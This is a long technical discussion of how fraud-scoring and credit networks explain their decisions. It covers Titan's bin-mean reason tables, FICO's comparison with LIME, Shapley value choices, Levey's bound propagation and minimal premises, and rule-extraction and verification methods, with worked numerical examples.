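The designer writes the reasons, and might attach the sentence "The amount of the transaction is too high" to the highest bin for the purchase amount. Titan's example table covers an input called SIC_RISK, evidently a measure of how risky the merchant's type of business is. It has five bins, the highest of which contains values above 5.12. The two highest bins have the same reason, that the purchase took place in a high-risk type of store, so an analyst couldn't tell from the sentence which of the two applied.

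Another drawing shows the analyst's screen for a cardholder whose transaction scored 699. It lists three reasons, which concern the amount of the transaction, the amounts of previous transactions and the location. The program keeps the distances only in a temporary table while it prepares the explanation, and Titan doesn't provide for showing them to the analyst. A reason whose bin mean was 5 points from the score would therefore look the same as one whose bin mean was 300 points away.

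Titan includes one check on the table. Once the issuer knows which past cases were fraudulent, the program can compare each bin's mean score with the actual outcomes in that bin. If they differ by more than a set amount, it uses fewer bins or more cases. This can correct a mean made unreliable by too few cases, but not a network that consistently scores some group of accounts too high. It also doesn't test whether the network used the input at all.

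### An example with four inputs

Suppose a new transaction also scores 699, and that the program looks up four inputs. All the bin means here are invented.

| Input | Bin of the new value | Mean score of past cases in that bin | Distance from 699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in the past 24 hours | Highest | 720 | 21 |
| Amount of the purchase | Highest | 640 | 59 |
| Type of merchant | Second highest | 410 | 289 |
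| Hour of the purchase | Evening | 180 | 519 |

The analyst would see three reasons: many purchases in the past 24 hours, a large amount and a high-risk type of store. Titan also allows for a cut-off, and the program drops any input whose distance exceeds it. With a cut-off of 100, only the number of purchases and the amount would remain.

The order depends on which mean is closest to the score. If the score were 650, the amount would come first, at a distance of 10, and the number of purchases second, at 70. The two change places at 680, halfway between their means. A slightly later hour could move the score from 679 to 681 and change the main reason, even if the amount and the number of purchases stayed the same.

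Titan's definition of the main reason allows this. He looks for the input that "alone most causes one to expect" the score, meaning the one that would have given the best guess if the program had known nothing else. An input with a bin mean of 950 would be stronger evidence of fraud than any of the four in the table, but at a score of 699 it would rank below the number of purchases and the amount, because it would suggest a higher score.

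### Scores above every bin mean

If the transaction scores 900 instead, all four bin means are below the score. Each distance is then the score minus the mean, so the input with the highest mean always comes first. The number of purchases leads the list at 750, 900 and 990. Something else, perhaps a combination of inputs, must have raised the score from 750 to 990, but the reasons and their order stay the same.

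The cut-off makes this problem worse, because the accounts that most need an explanation would reach the analyst without one. At a score of 830, the closest mean is 110 points away, so a cut-off of 100 removes every reason.

High scores often exceed all the bin means, because each mean also includes the ordinary cases in the bin. Suppose frauds score 900 and genuine cases score 50. A bin mean can reach 699 only if about 76% of the cases in the bin are fraudulent. A few bins might reach that level in Falcon's training data, which had a much higher proportion of fraud than ordinary traffic does. Suppose that in ordinary traffic one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that all the fraudulent accounts fall into a single bin containing 5% of accounts. Only 2% of the accounts in that bin are then fraudulent. Its mean is 67, the highest of any bin, so every score high enough to merit an analyst's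 attention would exceed all the means.

Titan suggests that a fraud system needs reasons only for bins whose mean is above the fraud threshold. With a table built from ordinary traffic, no bin's mean in this example would exceed it, so the program would give no reasons. The method therefore requires a sample with far more fraud than usual, and the means and the order of the reasons depend on how much fraud the designer includes.

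### Combinations and inputs that the network ignores

Each bin mean covers one input, so the table contains no information about combinations. In the earlier two-input network, heavy spending today gave a score of 0.73 for a customer who usually spends little and 0.17 for one who usually spends a lot. If light and heavy spenders are equally common, and each group spends an average amount as often as a heavy one, the mean is 0.45 in the bin for heavy spending today and 0.43 in the bin for light usual spending. Both are far below the light spender's 0.73, which results from the contrast between today's spending and usual spending. Engineers can avoid the problem for combinations they foresee by giving the network an input such as today's spending divided by usual spending.

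A combination can also make an irrelevant input look important. Suppose a network gives a score of 900 to accounts with both cash advances and a recent change of address, and 100 to all others. It ignores how far from home the customer shops. Among 1,000 past cases, 200 had cash advances, 200 had a change of address and 100 had both. Purchases far from home appeared in 100 of the 1,000 cases, and 90 of those also had both other signs. A new account with all three signs scores 900.

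| Sign | Mean score of past cases with it | Distance from 900 | Fall in score if the sign were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases far from home | 820 | 80 | 0 |
| Cash advances | 500 | 400 | 800 |
| Change of address | 500 | 400 | 800 |

Titan's method gives the distant purchases as the main reason, although the network would have given the same score without them. They come first because they usually occurred together with the combination that the network responds to. With the absence of a sign as the baseline, Levey's method gives the distant purchases a contribution of zero and each of the other signs a contribution of 800.

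Titan's check against actual outcomes wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the bin of accounts with distant purchases passes if the network's scores match the true amount of fraud in it.

### True to the model or true to the data

The distant purchases poorly explain what the network did, but they may be useful information about fraud. More than twenty years after Titan's application, researchers began to argue over the same choice in calculating Shapley values. The calculation requires the expected output when only some inputs are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest.

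- The interventional way holds the known inputs fixed and draws the others from the whole data set, even if the result is an impossible case. Its formula is E[f(x) | do(S)], where f is the model and S the set of known inputs.
- The observational way draws the others only from cases that match the known inputs. Its formula is E[f(x) | S].

Both give the same result if the inputs are unrelated to one another. Titan's bin mean is the observational quantity for a single input whose value is known to within the width of its bin.

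Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrated the difference with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while observational ones gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model used. They point out that this can be an advantage. If a lender leaves a sensitive attribute out of a model but other inputs stand in for it, an observational explanation may reveal this.

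They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose and support each side with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the other ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the amount that setting it to the average removes from the prediction.

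In the other experiment, the right answer was known independently of the model. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to use one gene from each group of similar ones. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to those the model didn't use.

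According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional choice for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the observational one in risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Titan's objection to fabricated inputs is the same.

Purchases far from home may help a fraud analyst decide whether to telephone the customer, even if the network didn't use them. But Titan also wanted explanations for refused loans and for meeting legal requirements. Telling an applicant that an input led to the refusal, when the model ignored it, would be false. Even in fraud work, a more accurate heading for his list would be "past accounts with these features had similar scores".

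FICO later patented a table that is true to the model in this respect (Fahner and Zoldi, 2021, *Fast automatic explanation of scored observations*). The patent cites Titan's, and its table stores what statisticians call partial dependence. For each value of an input, the program puts that value into every past case, scores all the cases and takes the mean score. In the patent's credit example, higher scores are better. One applicant's oldest credit line is 40 months old, which has a partial dependence of −0.7, while the best possible value for that input is 0.5. The applicant therefore loses 1.2 points, which makes "Age of Oldest Credit Line is too low" the second reason on the list, after a debt ratio that takes away 1.67 points.

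In the example with three warning signs, this removes distant purchases from the list, because the mean score over the 1,000 past cases is 180 whether all of them have distant purchases or none do. Cash advances raise the mean by 160 points, from 100 to 260. But the new account's score would fall by 800 points without them, so the calculation still misses most of their effect. It also uses fabricated cases again, which Titan wanted to avoid, although the program now scores them in advance.

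Fahner and Zoldi acknowledge that tables for single inputs are enough only if the model has no interactions between inputs. They therefore restrict the connections in the network, as FICO also did in designs with readable hidden units. They think an arbitrarily complex model generally can't be explained without approximations that may be crude. Titan claimed in his patent that his method would work with any neural network.

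### FICO's comparison with LIME

*Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, a FICO article by Scott Zoldi, presents Reason Reporter as an early form of explainable AI that still outperforms some newer techniques. The article links the technology to Falcon's launch in 1992, but the patent it mentions is from 1996, and Falcon's 1992 patent described Levey's method as the preferred one. US law barred patents on methods on sale for more than a year before the application, so Titan's version probably reached customers no earlier than February 1995.

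The product may also differ from the patent. FICO says the product stores "moments" of the past scores in each bin, a term that covers the mean and measures of spread. If the program uses the spread, a distance of 80 points could count for less in a bin where scores vary widely. The article doesn't give the formula.

FICO compared Reason Reporter with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the scores of altered cases and reports the inputs with the largest weights. The explanation describes the fitted formula, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) advises users to check how closely the formula matches the model near the case being explained.

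Each altered version's weight depends on how far it is from the original. For the light spender who spent heavily and scored 0.73, a simplified version of LIME could alter only today's spending and fit a line to the original score and the scores for one lower and one higher amount.

| Change in today's spending, in standard deviations | Score with lower spending | Score with higher spending | Slope of the line |
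|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.721 | 0.728 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Today's spending appears about nine times as important with the largest changes as with the smallest. According to FICO, LIME is too sensitive to irregularities close to the case, which Reason Reporter averages out.

FICO ran both methods on a sample of high-scoring frauds, using Falcon's network to score LIME's altered versions. The two methods gave the same top three reasons in 11% of cases and shared two of the three in 53%. It is unclear whether the 53% includes the 11%, so they shared at most one reason in either 47% or 36% of cases. This agreement is well above chance. If each method picked three codes at random from a list of 30, they would agree on all three in one case in 4,060 and on at least two in about 2% of cases.

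Experts then judged the explanations. In one case, Reason Reporter's reasons were high amounts and frequent authorisations, while LIME's main reason was the rate of cash withdrawals over the past two days, for which the account showed no evidence. In another, the rate of PIN declines was a reason in LIME's explanation, although the customer's PIN had never been declined. FICO says it saw this behaviour repeatedly and concludes that Reason Reporter is superior. It does not say how many cases or experts there were, and it chose the two examples itself.

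The experts could tell whether a reason fitted the account, but their judgment didn't show whether the network had used the input. A network may respond to an input even when its value is zero. Perhaps this one had learned that a new account without PIN declines is more suspicious than an old one. FICO could have checked by changing the PIN decline rate and running the network again. If the score had changed, LIME's reason would have been correct about the network, even if it looked strange to the experts. The article doesn't report such a test.

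Reason Reporter would be unlikely to make this apparent mistake. Most accounts have no PIN declines, so the bin for zero declines has a low mean score, far from any high score. This spares analysts some baffling reasons, but if the network had wrongly learned to treat the absence of PIN declines as suspicious, LIME might reveal the fault and Reason Reporter almost certainly wouldn't.

FICO's comparison can show how often the two methods agree and which reasons its experts find believable, but not which method describes the network correctly, because there is no known right answer. Testing this requires a model whose workings are known. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used models made of explicit rules and treated each explanation as a prediction of the model's positive decisions. LIME's explanations had a false positive rate of 19.78% on a set of credit data from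 FICO, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a set of loans. The competing methods had rates of zero, although they had the advantage of drawing their explanations from the rules themselves. These results support FICO's distrust of LIME, but they don't show that Reason Reporter would have done better.

### Independent tests on fraud data

Researchers outside the vendors have rarely studied explanations of card fraud scores. Mill, Garn and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities in Real Time Fraud Detection*, searched the literature from 2000 to 2021 and found one paper that applied explainable AI to credit card fraud. In a separate survey of 56 papers on card fraud models, they found seven that focused on models people can read directly. The other 49 proposed opaque or complicated models and did not try to explain the results.

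More papers have appeared since, but few test the explanations. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) cites a review by Zafar and Wu, which found that over 80% of studies in this field judged explanations by how well the model predicted fraud. A model can predict fraud well and still give wrong explanations, so its predictive performance doesn't show whether its explanations are correct.

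Uddin and Aziz tested SHAP on 590,540 online card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. They applied it to several kinds of model and measured how consistently it ranked the inputs across 30 random samples. On their scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

| Model | Agreement between SHAP rankings |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees | 0.99 |
| LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences | 0.50 |
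| GraphSAGE, a neural network that links related transactions | 1.00 |

The LSTM's explanations were also close to random in a test of whether the five highest-ranked inputs affected its output. The rankings that two versions of SHAP produced for this network had a correlation of only 0.49. The LSTM itself may have been unreliable, though. Its accuracy on a standard measure fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.84 on the final test data, far more than it had varied between rounds of cross-validation.

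GraphSAGE's perfect result means less than it appears to, because SHAP explained only the last part of that network. The inputs SHAP ranked were values computed by the earlier layers. These values have no assigned meaning, so an analyst couldn't turn them into reasons.

Tests on other kinds of data give conflicting results on whether SHAP or LIME is more stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) generally found SHAP more stable, whereas *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME the most stable of six methods on German credit data. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied both to a neural network, using bank and home-loan data, and rated both unstable. These studies used different models and definitions of stability, so an issuer can't choose a method based on one of them alone.

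LIME's random alterations are one source of instability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact input values with bins, as Titan's table does, and measured how much the explanations changed. When the bins held equal numbers of cases, LIME's explanations changed by less than its own background noise, which gives some independent support to FICO's complaint about noise.

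These studies did not include Titan's method. It would do well in a test of repeatability, because the same table always gives the same reasons for the same case. But in the example with three warning signs, it would always name the distant purchases as a reason, even though they don't affect the network's score.

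## Inputs that settle a decision, and rules drawn from the network

Levey's contributions and Titan's table both produce ranked lists of reasons, but an analyst who has read the top three can't be sure that they would have been enough for the decision without the fourth. Another kind of explanation names a set of inputs that settles the decision, meaning that as long as those inputs keep their present values, the decision stays the same whatever values the others take. Such a claim is either true or false of the network, and a single counterexample refutes it.

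### Rules from a network that had none

Expert systems could explain their decisions this way because their rules already named the inputs that settled them. If a medical program advises against a drug and displays the rule "if the patient is allergic to this drug, do not give it", the doctor knows that the patient's weight and temperature made no difference. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined an expert system as a "knowledge-based source of advice and explanation", which excludes programs that give only advice.

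In *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, a patent he applied for in 1985, Gallant (1988) describes writing the rules as the slowest and most expensive step in building an expert system, and says that experts often have trouble putting their knowledge into rules. Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, trained a network on examples instead. His program, MACIE, then produced rules from the network when a user asked for a justification.

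Every variable in MACIE is true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). A unit multiplies these values by its weights and adds the products. A positive sum means true and a negative sum means false. The program can often settle the sign before it has all the values, by comparing the sum so far with the most that the missing values could add or subtract. The answer is final if

|sum over the known inputs| > sum of the |weights| of the unknown inputs

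Gallant's example is a fictional disease, inflamed plethorus. Its unit gives fever a weight of 2, being overweight −2 and a high white cell count 2. A patient who has a fever and isn't overweight scores 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 4. The white cell count could change this by only 2, so the diagnosis is certain without it, and the justification is "if the patient has a fever and is not overweight, then inflamed plethorus". Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, found it amusing that MACIE produced such rules although its knowledge base contained none.

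A later system by Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, described in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, uses the same inequality. They compared it with MACIE on 56 invented patients, each with six yes-or-no symptoms. MACIE needed 231 answers, about four per patient, and their system needed 202. Partial information was therefore often enough to reach a decision, at least in a problem this small.

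Rules from a trained network can also differ from those an engineer would write. Gallant trained a network to diagnose faults in an imaginary lemonade factory from eight unreliable gauges. It chose correctly among nine diagnoses in about 81% of test examples, while always giving the most common answer would have been right in 51%. The network diagnoses a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges look normal, if the other gauges show the pattern such a fault produces. A hand-written rule would probably have started from the hydrogen gauges.

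Levey knew of Gallant's patent and thought its three-valued units too limited. A unit that can only be true, false or unknown can't represent a moderately high risk. Backpropagation doesn't work on such units either, because it needs outputs that change gradually with the weights. Levey also objected to MACIE's explanations. The system could justify a final answer but not a provisional one, and it left out the less important conditions without measuring them. Levey extended Gallant's idea to networks with continuous values and hidden layers. The European search report on Levey's application lists a 1988 journal article by Gallant as relevant earlier work.

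### Bounds, layer by layer

Levey's program works out the lowest and highest value that each unit could have, given the known inputs, and passes both to the next layer. At the last layer these limits are the output bounds. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user chooses a range for the unknown inputs. For a numerical input this is either the smallest and largest value in the data, or the average plus and minus r standard deviations, where r is the user's choice. A yes-or-no input ranges from −1 to 1.
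2. For each hidden unit, the program computes the lowest possible sum. A known input adds its value times its weight. An unknown input adds its weight times its minimum if the weight is positive, and its weight times its maximum if the weight is negative. For the highest possible sum, the program swaps minimum and maximum.
3. It applies the unit's function to both sums, which gives the unit's own lowest and highest values.
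4. It treats those values as the ranges of the inputs to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the output.

For example, suppose the two-input network from the first section is scoring a customer who has spent heavily today (x₁ = 2), and the issuer has no record of the customer's usual spending (x₂). If r is 2, x₂ may lie anywhere between −2 and 2.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
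|---|---|---|
| Sum at A, 3 − 2x₂ | −1 (at x₂ = 2) | 7 (at x₂ = −2) |
| A | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Sum at B, 3x₂ − 8 | −14 (at x₂ = −2) | −2 (at x₂ = 2) |
| B | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Sum at the output, 4A + 3B − 3 | −1.92 | 1.35 |
| Score | 0.13 | 0.79 |

A decision is a conclusion if no values of the unknown inputs could change it. A decision to flag the account is therefore a conclusion when the lower bound is above the threshold, and a decision to pass it is one when the upper bound is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the program can pass this account without knowing the customer's usual spending. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision remains tentative because the threshold lies between the bounds.

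The guarantee covers only values in the chosen range. With r at 1, the bounds narrow to 0.48 and 0.73, so an issuer with a threshold of 0.45 would conclude that it should flag the account. But the habitual heavy spender, whose usual spending is two standard deviations above average, scores only 0.17 after spending the same amount. It is safer to set the range from the smallest to the largest value in the data, although a new customer can fall outside that too.

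Levey says that his method works with any function at the units, but step 3 requires one that never falls as the sum rises. The logistic function meets this condition, but a bell-shaped function such as e^(−s²) doesn't. For sums from −1 to 1, e^(−s²) is 0.37 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the calculated limits would both be 0.37 and would exclude almost every possible value.

### Why the bounds can be too wide

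If the function is increasing and the ranges hold, each hidden unit's true value lies between its limits, so the output's true value lies between the limits computed from them. The program may label a settled decision tentative, but never the reverse.

It does make the first mistake often. In the example, the score varies from 0.17 to 0.73 as x₂ goes from 2 to −2, but the computed range is 0.13 to 0.79. To reach 0.79, the customer's usual spending would have to be −2 at hidden unit A and +2 at hidden unit B at the same time. With a threshold of 0.75, no possible value of x₂ would get this account flagged, yet the program would still treat the decision as tentative.

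The loss can be total, as when two hidden units both compute tanh(x), a curve like the logistic function that runs from −1 to 1, and the output unit gives one a weight of +1 and the other −1. Their weighted sum is always 0. But if x lies between −1 and 1, each unit lies between −0.76 and 0.76, and Levey's rule gives bounds of −1.52 and +1.52 on the sum. The bounds are too wide because the program passes on only each unit's limits, and not the fact that the two units move together.

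Gallant had already dealt with one version of this problem. When MACIE has to choose among several answers, it picks the one with the highest sum. In Gallant's example, two of the answers have sums of 4 and −3 so far, and two inputs are unknown. The first answer gives these inputs weights of 3 and −4, and the second gives them 2 and −5. Gallant compares the two sums directly. Because the unknown inputs affect both sums in almost the same way, they can change the gap of 7 by at most |3 − 2| + |−4 + 5| = 2, so the second answer cannot win. Levey's test for choices of this kind compares separate bounds. The first sum could end anywhere from −3 to 11 and the second anywhere from −10 to 4, and because these ranges overlap, the test would not have ruled out the second answer.

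Levey did allow for one dependence between inputs. Exactly one of the four region inputs must be 1 and the others −1, so if the customer's region is unknown, his program tries the four possibilities in turn. With weights of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the region adds between −4 and 2 to the sum. Four unrelated yes-or-no inputs with the same weights could add between −4 and 4.

He ignored other dependences, which would matter a great deal with as many inputs as Falcon's. Suppose a hidden unit gives 100 unknown inputs a weight of 0.1 each, and each input can lie up to two standard deviations from its average. The limits on their total are −20 and 20, wide enough to take a logistic unit's output from almost 0 to almost 1. If the inputs were unrelated, their total would have a standard deviation of 1 and would hardly ever fall outside −4 to 4. The limits are so much wider because they allow for a customer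 who is extreme in all 100 inputs at once, each in the direction that moves the unit furthest.

### The search for minimal premises

After reaching a conclusion, the program searches for a smaller set of known inputs that would still support it, which Levey calls the minimal premises. It first treats each known input as unknown, one at a time, and records how far this moves the relevant bound towards the threshold. The figure can't be negative, because treating an input as unknown can only widen the bounds.

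It then drops inputs in order, starting with the one that moved the bound least. After each one, it checks whether the conclusion still holds with all the dropped inputs unknown. At the first failure, it puts back the last input it dropped and stops. The remaining inputs are the minimal premises.

In a network without hidden units, this finds the smallest possible set. Dropping a given input always reduces the margin by the same amount, so the inputs that reduce it least can be dropped first until the margin runs out. With hidden units, the reduction depends on which other inputs have already been dropped. The next example uses the earlier account, with cash advances, distant purchases and an unusual hour, and a threshold of 500. Its lower bounds are invented, but a hidden unit that responds to either of the first two signs would produce similar figures.

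| Inputs treated as unknown | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| Cash advances | 880 |
| Distant purchases | 870 |
| Hour | 790 |
| Cash advances and distant purchases | 100 |
| Cash advances and hour | 770 |
| Distant purchases and hour | 760 |

The program drops the cash advances first, and the bound of 880 is still above the threshold. When it drops the distant purchases as well, the bound falls to 100 and the search ends. The program gives the distant purchases and the hour as the minimal premises, but it never tests dropping the hour. With the cash advances and the hour both unknown, the bound is 770, so the distant purchases would have been enough on their own.

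Putting back an input that fails the check, then continuing down the list, solves this problem. One pass through all the known inputs leaves a set from which no more can be removed, with at most one check per input. Levey's program makes a similar check when it generates rules for the whole network, so he evidently could have done this.

Even then, there may be more than one sufficient set. The last line of the table shows that the cash advances would also have been enough on their own, so ruling out the distant purchases wouldn't clear the account. Knowing which inputs were enough to reach the decision therefore doesn't tell the analyst what would reverse it.

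### The loan again

The applicant's 11 known inputs were enough to settle the approval, because neither of the two missing ones, the number of retail accounts and the time in the present job, could have changed it. Levey lists how far each known input moved the lower bound, scaled so that the largest figure is 100.

| Input | Value | Scaled effect on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts now 30 or more days overdue | 0 | 100.0 |
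| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 2 | 96.3 |
| Bank cards listed as references | 1 | 78.0 |
| Accounts opened in the last 18 months | 0 | 65.6 |
| Accounts currently open | 1 | 54.2 |
| Share of accounts ever 60 or more days overdue | 0% | 44.7 |
| Derogatory public records | 0 | 33.1 |
| Accounts ever 90 or more days overdue | 0 | 25.8 |
| Months at current address | 276 | 20.9 |
| Age | 40 | 17.7 |
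| Months in the credit agency's file | 25 | 3.3 |

The two credit inquiries rank second here, although they had counted very slightly against approval when the program compared them with the average. The results are consistent because an applicant with an unknown number of inquiries might have had a dozen, and knowing that there were only two excludes that. The short credit history was the only factor that clearly weakened the decision in that comparison, yet knowing it makes almost no difference to the bound, presumably because 25 months is already close to the worst value the program has to allow for.

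The minimal premises were all the inputs except the last. This explanation is nearly useless to a loan officer, who learns only that ten of the eleven facts were enough. If the search stopped with ten inputs left, it had also made only two checks, one without the credit history, which succeeded, and one without the credit history or the age, which failed. The program never tried to remove any of the nine inputs above the age, and with three hidden units in the network, some of them may have been unnecessary.

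Levey also ran the case with only the eight inputs that came from a credit report. The network still approved the loan, but the decision was now tentative, and the program ranked the five missing inputs by how useful they would be. To do this, it gave each input a low and then a high value and averaged the sizes of the resulting changes in the output. The number of bank cards ranked first at 100, time in the present job second at 96.5, and time at the current address last at 31.7. MACIE would have asked for a single input without showing how the others compared. However, Gallant, unlike Levey, allowed each question to have a cost, so that the program could favor questions with lower costs. These costs would matter to a fraud analyst deciding whether to telephone a customer or wait for a merchant's records.

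In card fraud, the computer usually has all the inputs because it calculates them from the issuer's own records. Every decision is then a conclusion, so the analyst can learn something only from the minimal premises. Wide bounds also do the most harm when the program is finding these premises. With 200 inputs, the bounds may reach the threshold after the program has dropped only a few, and the explanation would then list nearly everything the issuer knows about the account.

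### Rules for the whole network

Minimal premises explain one case. Levey also wanted rules that described the network in general, so his program invents cases and finds the minimal premises for each. It searches a tree in which every level stands for one input. At each level it tries every possible value of that input, and also tries leaving it unknown. A numerical input has too many values to try, so the program uses three: the average, a low value a quarter of the way from the minimum to the maximum, and a high value three-quarters of the way. When the values along a path are enough for a conclusion, the program checks that it needs all of them. If so, it prints them as a rule. His example is this:

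*If* the numbers of new accounts and accounts now overdue are low, the share of accounts ever 60 days overdue is low, the number of open accounts is medium, and the number of bank cards and time in the present job are high, *then* approve.

Levey says that an applicant with these six values will be approved whatever the other seven inputs are. That is true only of the exact values. If the number of open accounts in the data runs from 0 to 20, "low" means 5, and the proof doesn't cover an applicant who has 4. Networks with hidden units can rise and fall between two tested values, as the heavy spender's score did. The program could have avoided this problem by treating "low" as a range when it computed the bounds, which requires no new mathematics. Levey describes the rules as an approximate aid that none of his other methods depends on.

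The search also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Each numerical input has four branches, so 13 inputs have 4¹³ combinations, about 67 million. With 200 inputs, the number of combinations has 121 digits. The search abandons a path as soon as it reaches a conclusion, and the user can set a maximum number of conditions per rule. A maximum of six leaves 1.6 million combinations in the loan network, but 61 trillion in a network with 200 inputs.

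Even a complete list of rules might be too long to read. Gallant's unit for inflamed plethorus is true whenever at least two of its three signs are present, which takes three separate rules to express. A unit that requires any 10 of 20 signs would take 184,756 rules.

### Other ways to extract rules in the 1990s

Levey was one of many people working on the problem. His US patent lists several conference papers on rules from neural networks that appeared between 1988 and 1991, and the field grew quickly after that. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle reviewed it in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (1995). They grouped the methods into those that examine the network unit by unit, those that study only its inputs and outputs, and hybrids of the two. They also distinguished accuracy, which is how often the rules give the right answer,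 from fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network. Vendors could easily confuse the two.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), found a way to shorten the list of rules. They grouped similar weights at each unit, gave every weight in a group the same value, and discarded the groups that made no difference. They could then write what remained as "if at least M of these N conditions are true", so that one line replaced the three rules for inflamed plethorus, or the 184,756 for the larger unit. The method worked well partly because their networks started as approximate rules about DNA sequences, which training then corrected. The units therefore had meanings from the beginning and behaved almost like switches. Fraud networks usually started from random weights and so lacked these advantages.

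*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) describes the approach closest to Levey's. It also gives every unit a lowest and a highest value, but it passes these limits backwards through the network as well as forwards. To test a rule, the program assumes that the rule's conditions hold and its conclusion does not, then tightens the limits until they either stop changing or reach a contradiction, which proves the rule.

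This succeeds on the two units that both compute tanh(x). Suppose the first minus the second could reach 0.5. Since both units stay between −0.76 and 0.76, the first would have to be at least −0.26 and the second at most 0.26. Both depend on the same x, so x must lie between −0.27 and 0.27, which keeps both units between −0.26 and 0.26. Now the first has to be at least 0.24 and the second at most −0.24. No x satisfies both conditions, so the difference cannot reach 0.5, whereas Levey's bounds would have allowed a difference of up to 1.52. Thrun's conditions are also ranges instead of single values, which removes the gap between "low" and "medium" in Levey's rules. His program can still fail to decide whether a true rule holds, because it carries only a range for each unit from one round to the next, not which values occur together.

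Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), builds a decision tree that imitates a network, without proving that the two always agree. It makes up cases, records the network's decisions and fits the tree to them without using its weights. TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs, so it doesn't run short of examples deep in the tree. Like Titan's method, it works with any model. On four test problems, the trees agreed with the networks in roughly 86% to 96% of cases.

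Fidelity figures like these would need careful interpretation in fraud detection. If a network flags 1% of accounts, a tree with the single rule "never flag" agrees with it 99% of the time but explains nothing. An analyst needs the tree to match the network on flagged accounts, and high overall fidelity is weak evidence of that.

### Interval bounds and exact proofs since 2018

Levey's calculation reappeared in research on a different problem. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to a person, can make an image network give the wrong label, and researchers wanted to prove that no such change existed for a given picture. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal and colleagues let every pixel vary slightly and passed the resulting ranges through the layers, using Levey's rule for positive and negative weights. During training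 they penalised the network whenever its bounds allowed a wrong answer, so that it learned weights for which this simple calculation gives usefully narrow bounds. Training this way usually makes a network somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. HNC could in principle have trained a fraud network the same way and obtained shorter lists of premises.

Other methods tighten the bounds of an existing network by keeping the inputs in the formula. For x between −1 and 1, tanh(x) is always within 0.083 of 0.76x. If two units both compute tanh(x), the difference between them is at most (0.76x + 0.083) − (0.76x − 0.083). The terms in x cancel, leaving about 0.17, so the bounds shrink from ±1.52 to ±0.17.

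In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva use an exact check instead of bounds. They translate the network into constraints and give them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. They free one input at a time and use the solver to check whether any values of the free inputs would change the decision. If so, they fix that input again. Unlike Levey's search, this one continues after a failure and doesn't rely on approximate bounds. The inputs that remain fixed form a sufficient reason, and freeing any one of them would allow the decision to change. An engineer can also add constraints to exclude impossible applicants, for example that an account which has been 90 days late must have been 60 days late.

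Finding such an explanation exactly takes computing time that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the size of the network. Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of at most 20 units. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues still described scale as a serious obstacle in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which speeds up the search by first solving it on a smaller substitute network. They tested the method on classifiers of small pictures, such as handwritten digits and road signs. Checking a single property is feasible on larger networks than finding a whole explanation. Since 2022, the annual competition for tools that check properties has included an image network with 138 million weights, though with questions that let only some of the pixels change. The language models of 2026, with many billions of weights, are far too large for exact methods.

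A fraud network from the 1990s, with perhaps 200 inputs and a few dozen hidden units, is small by comparison. The unknown inputs would be harder to handle, because Levey let each one take any value in its range, while proofs about images usually let each pixel change only slightly. Exact methods would keep superfluous premises off the list, but the list might still be long. Some possible customer with the same ten most suspicious features as the account may well have values for the other 190 inputs that would cause the network to let the purchase through.

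## Giving the hidden units a readable meaning

Levey's contributions, Titan's table and the minimal premises all describe a decision in terms of the network's inputs and leave out what the hidden units compute. When the light spender in the two-input network spent heavily and scored 0.73, Levey's method gave today's spending as the only significant reason. But nearly all of that score came through hidden unit A, which reached 0.99 because today's spending was high and usual spending was low. If A had been labelled "spending far more than usual", the analyst could have read the reason from that label.

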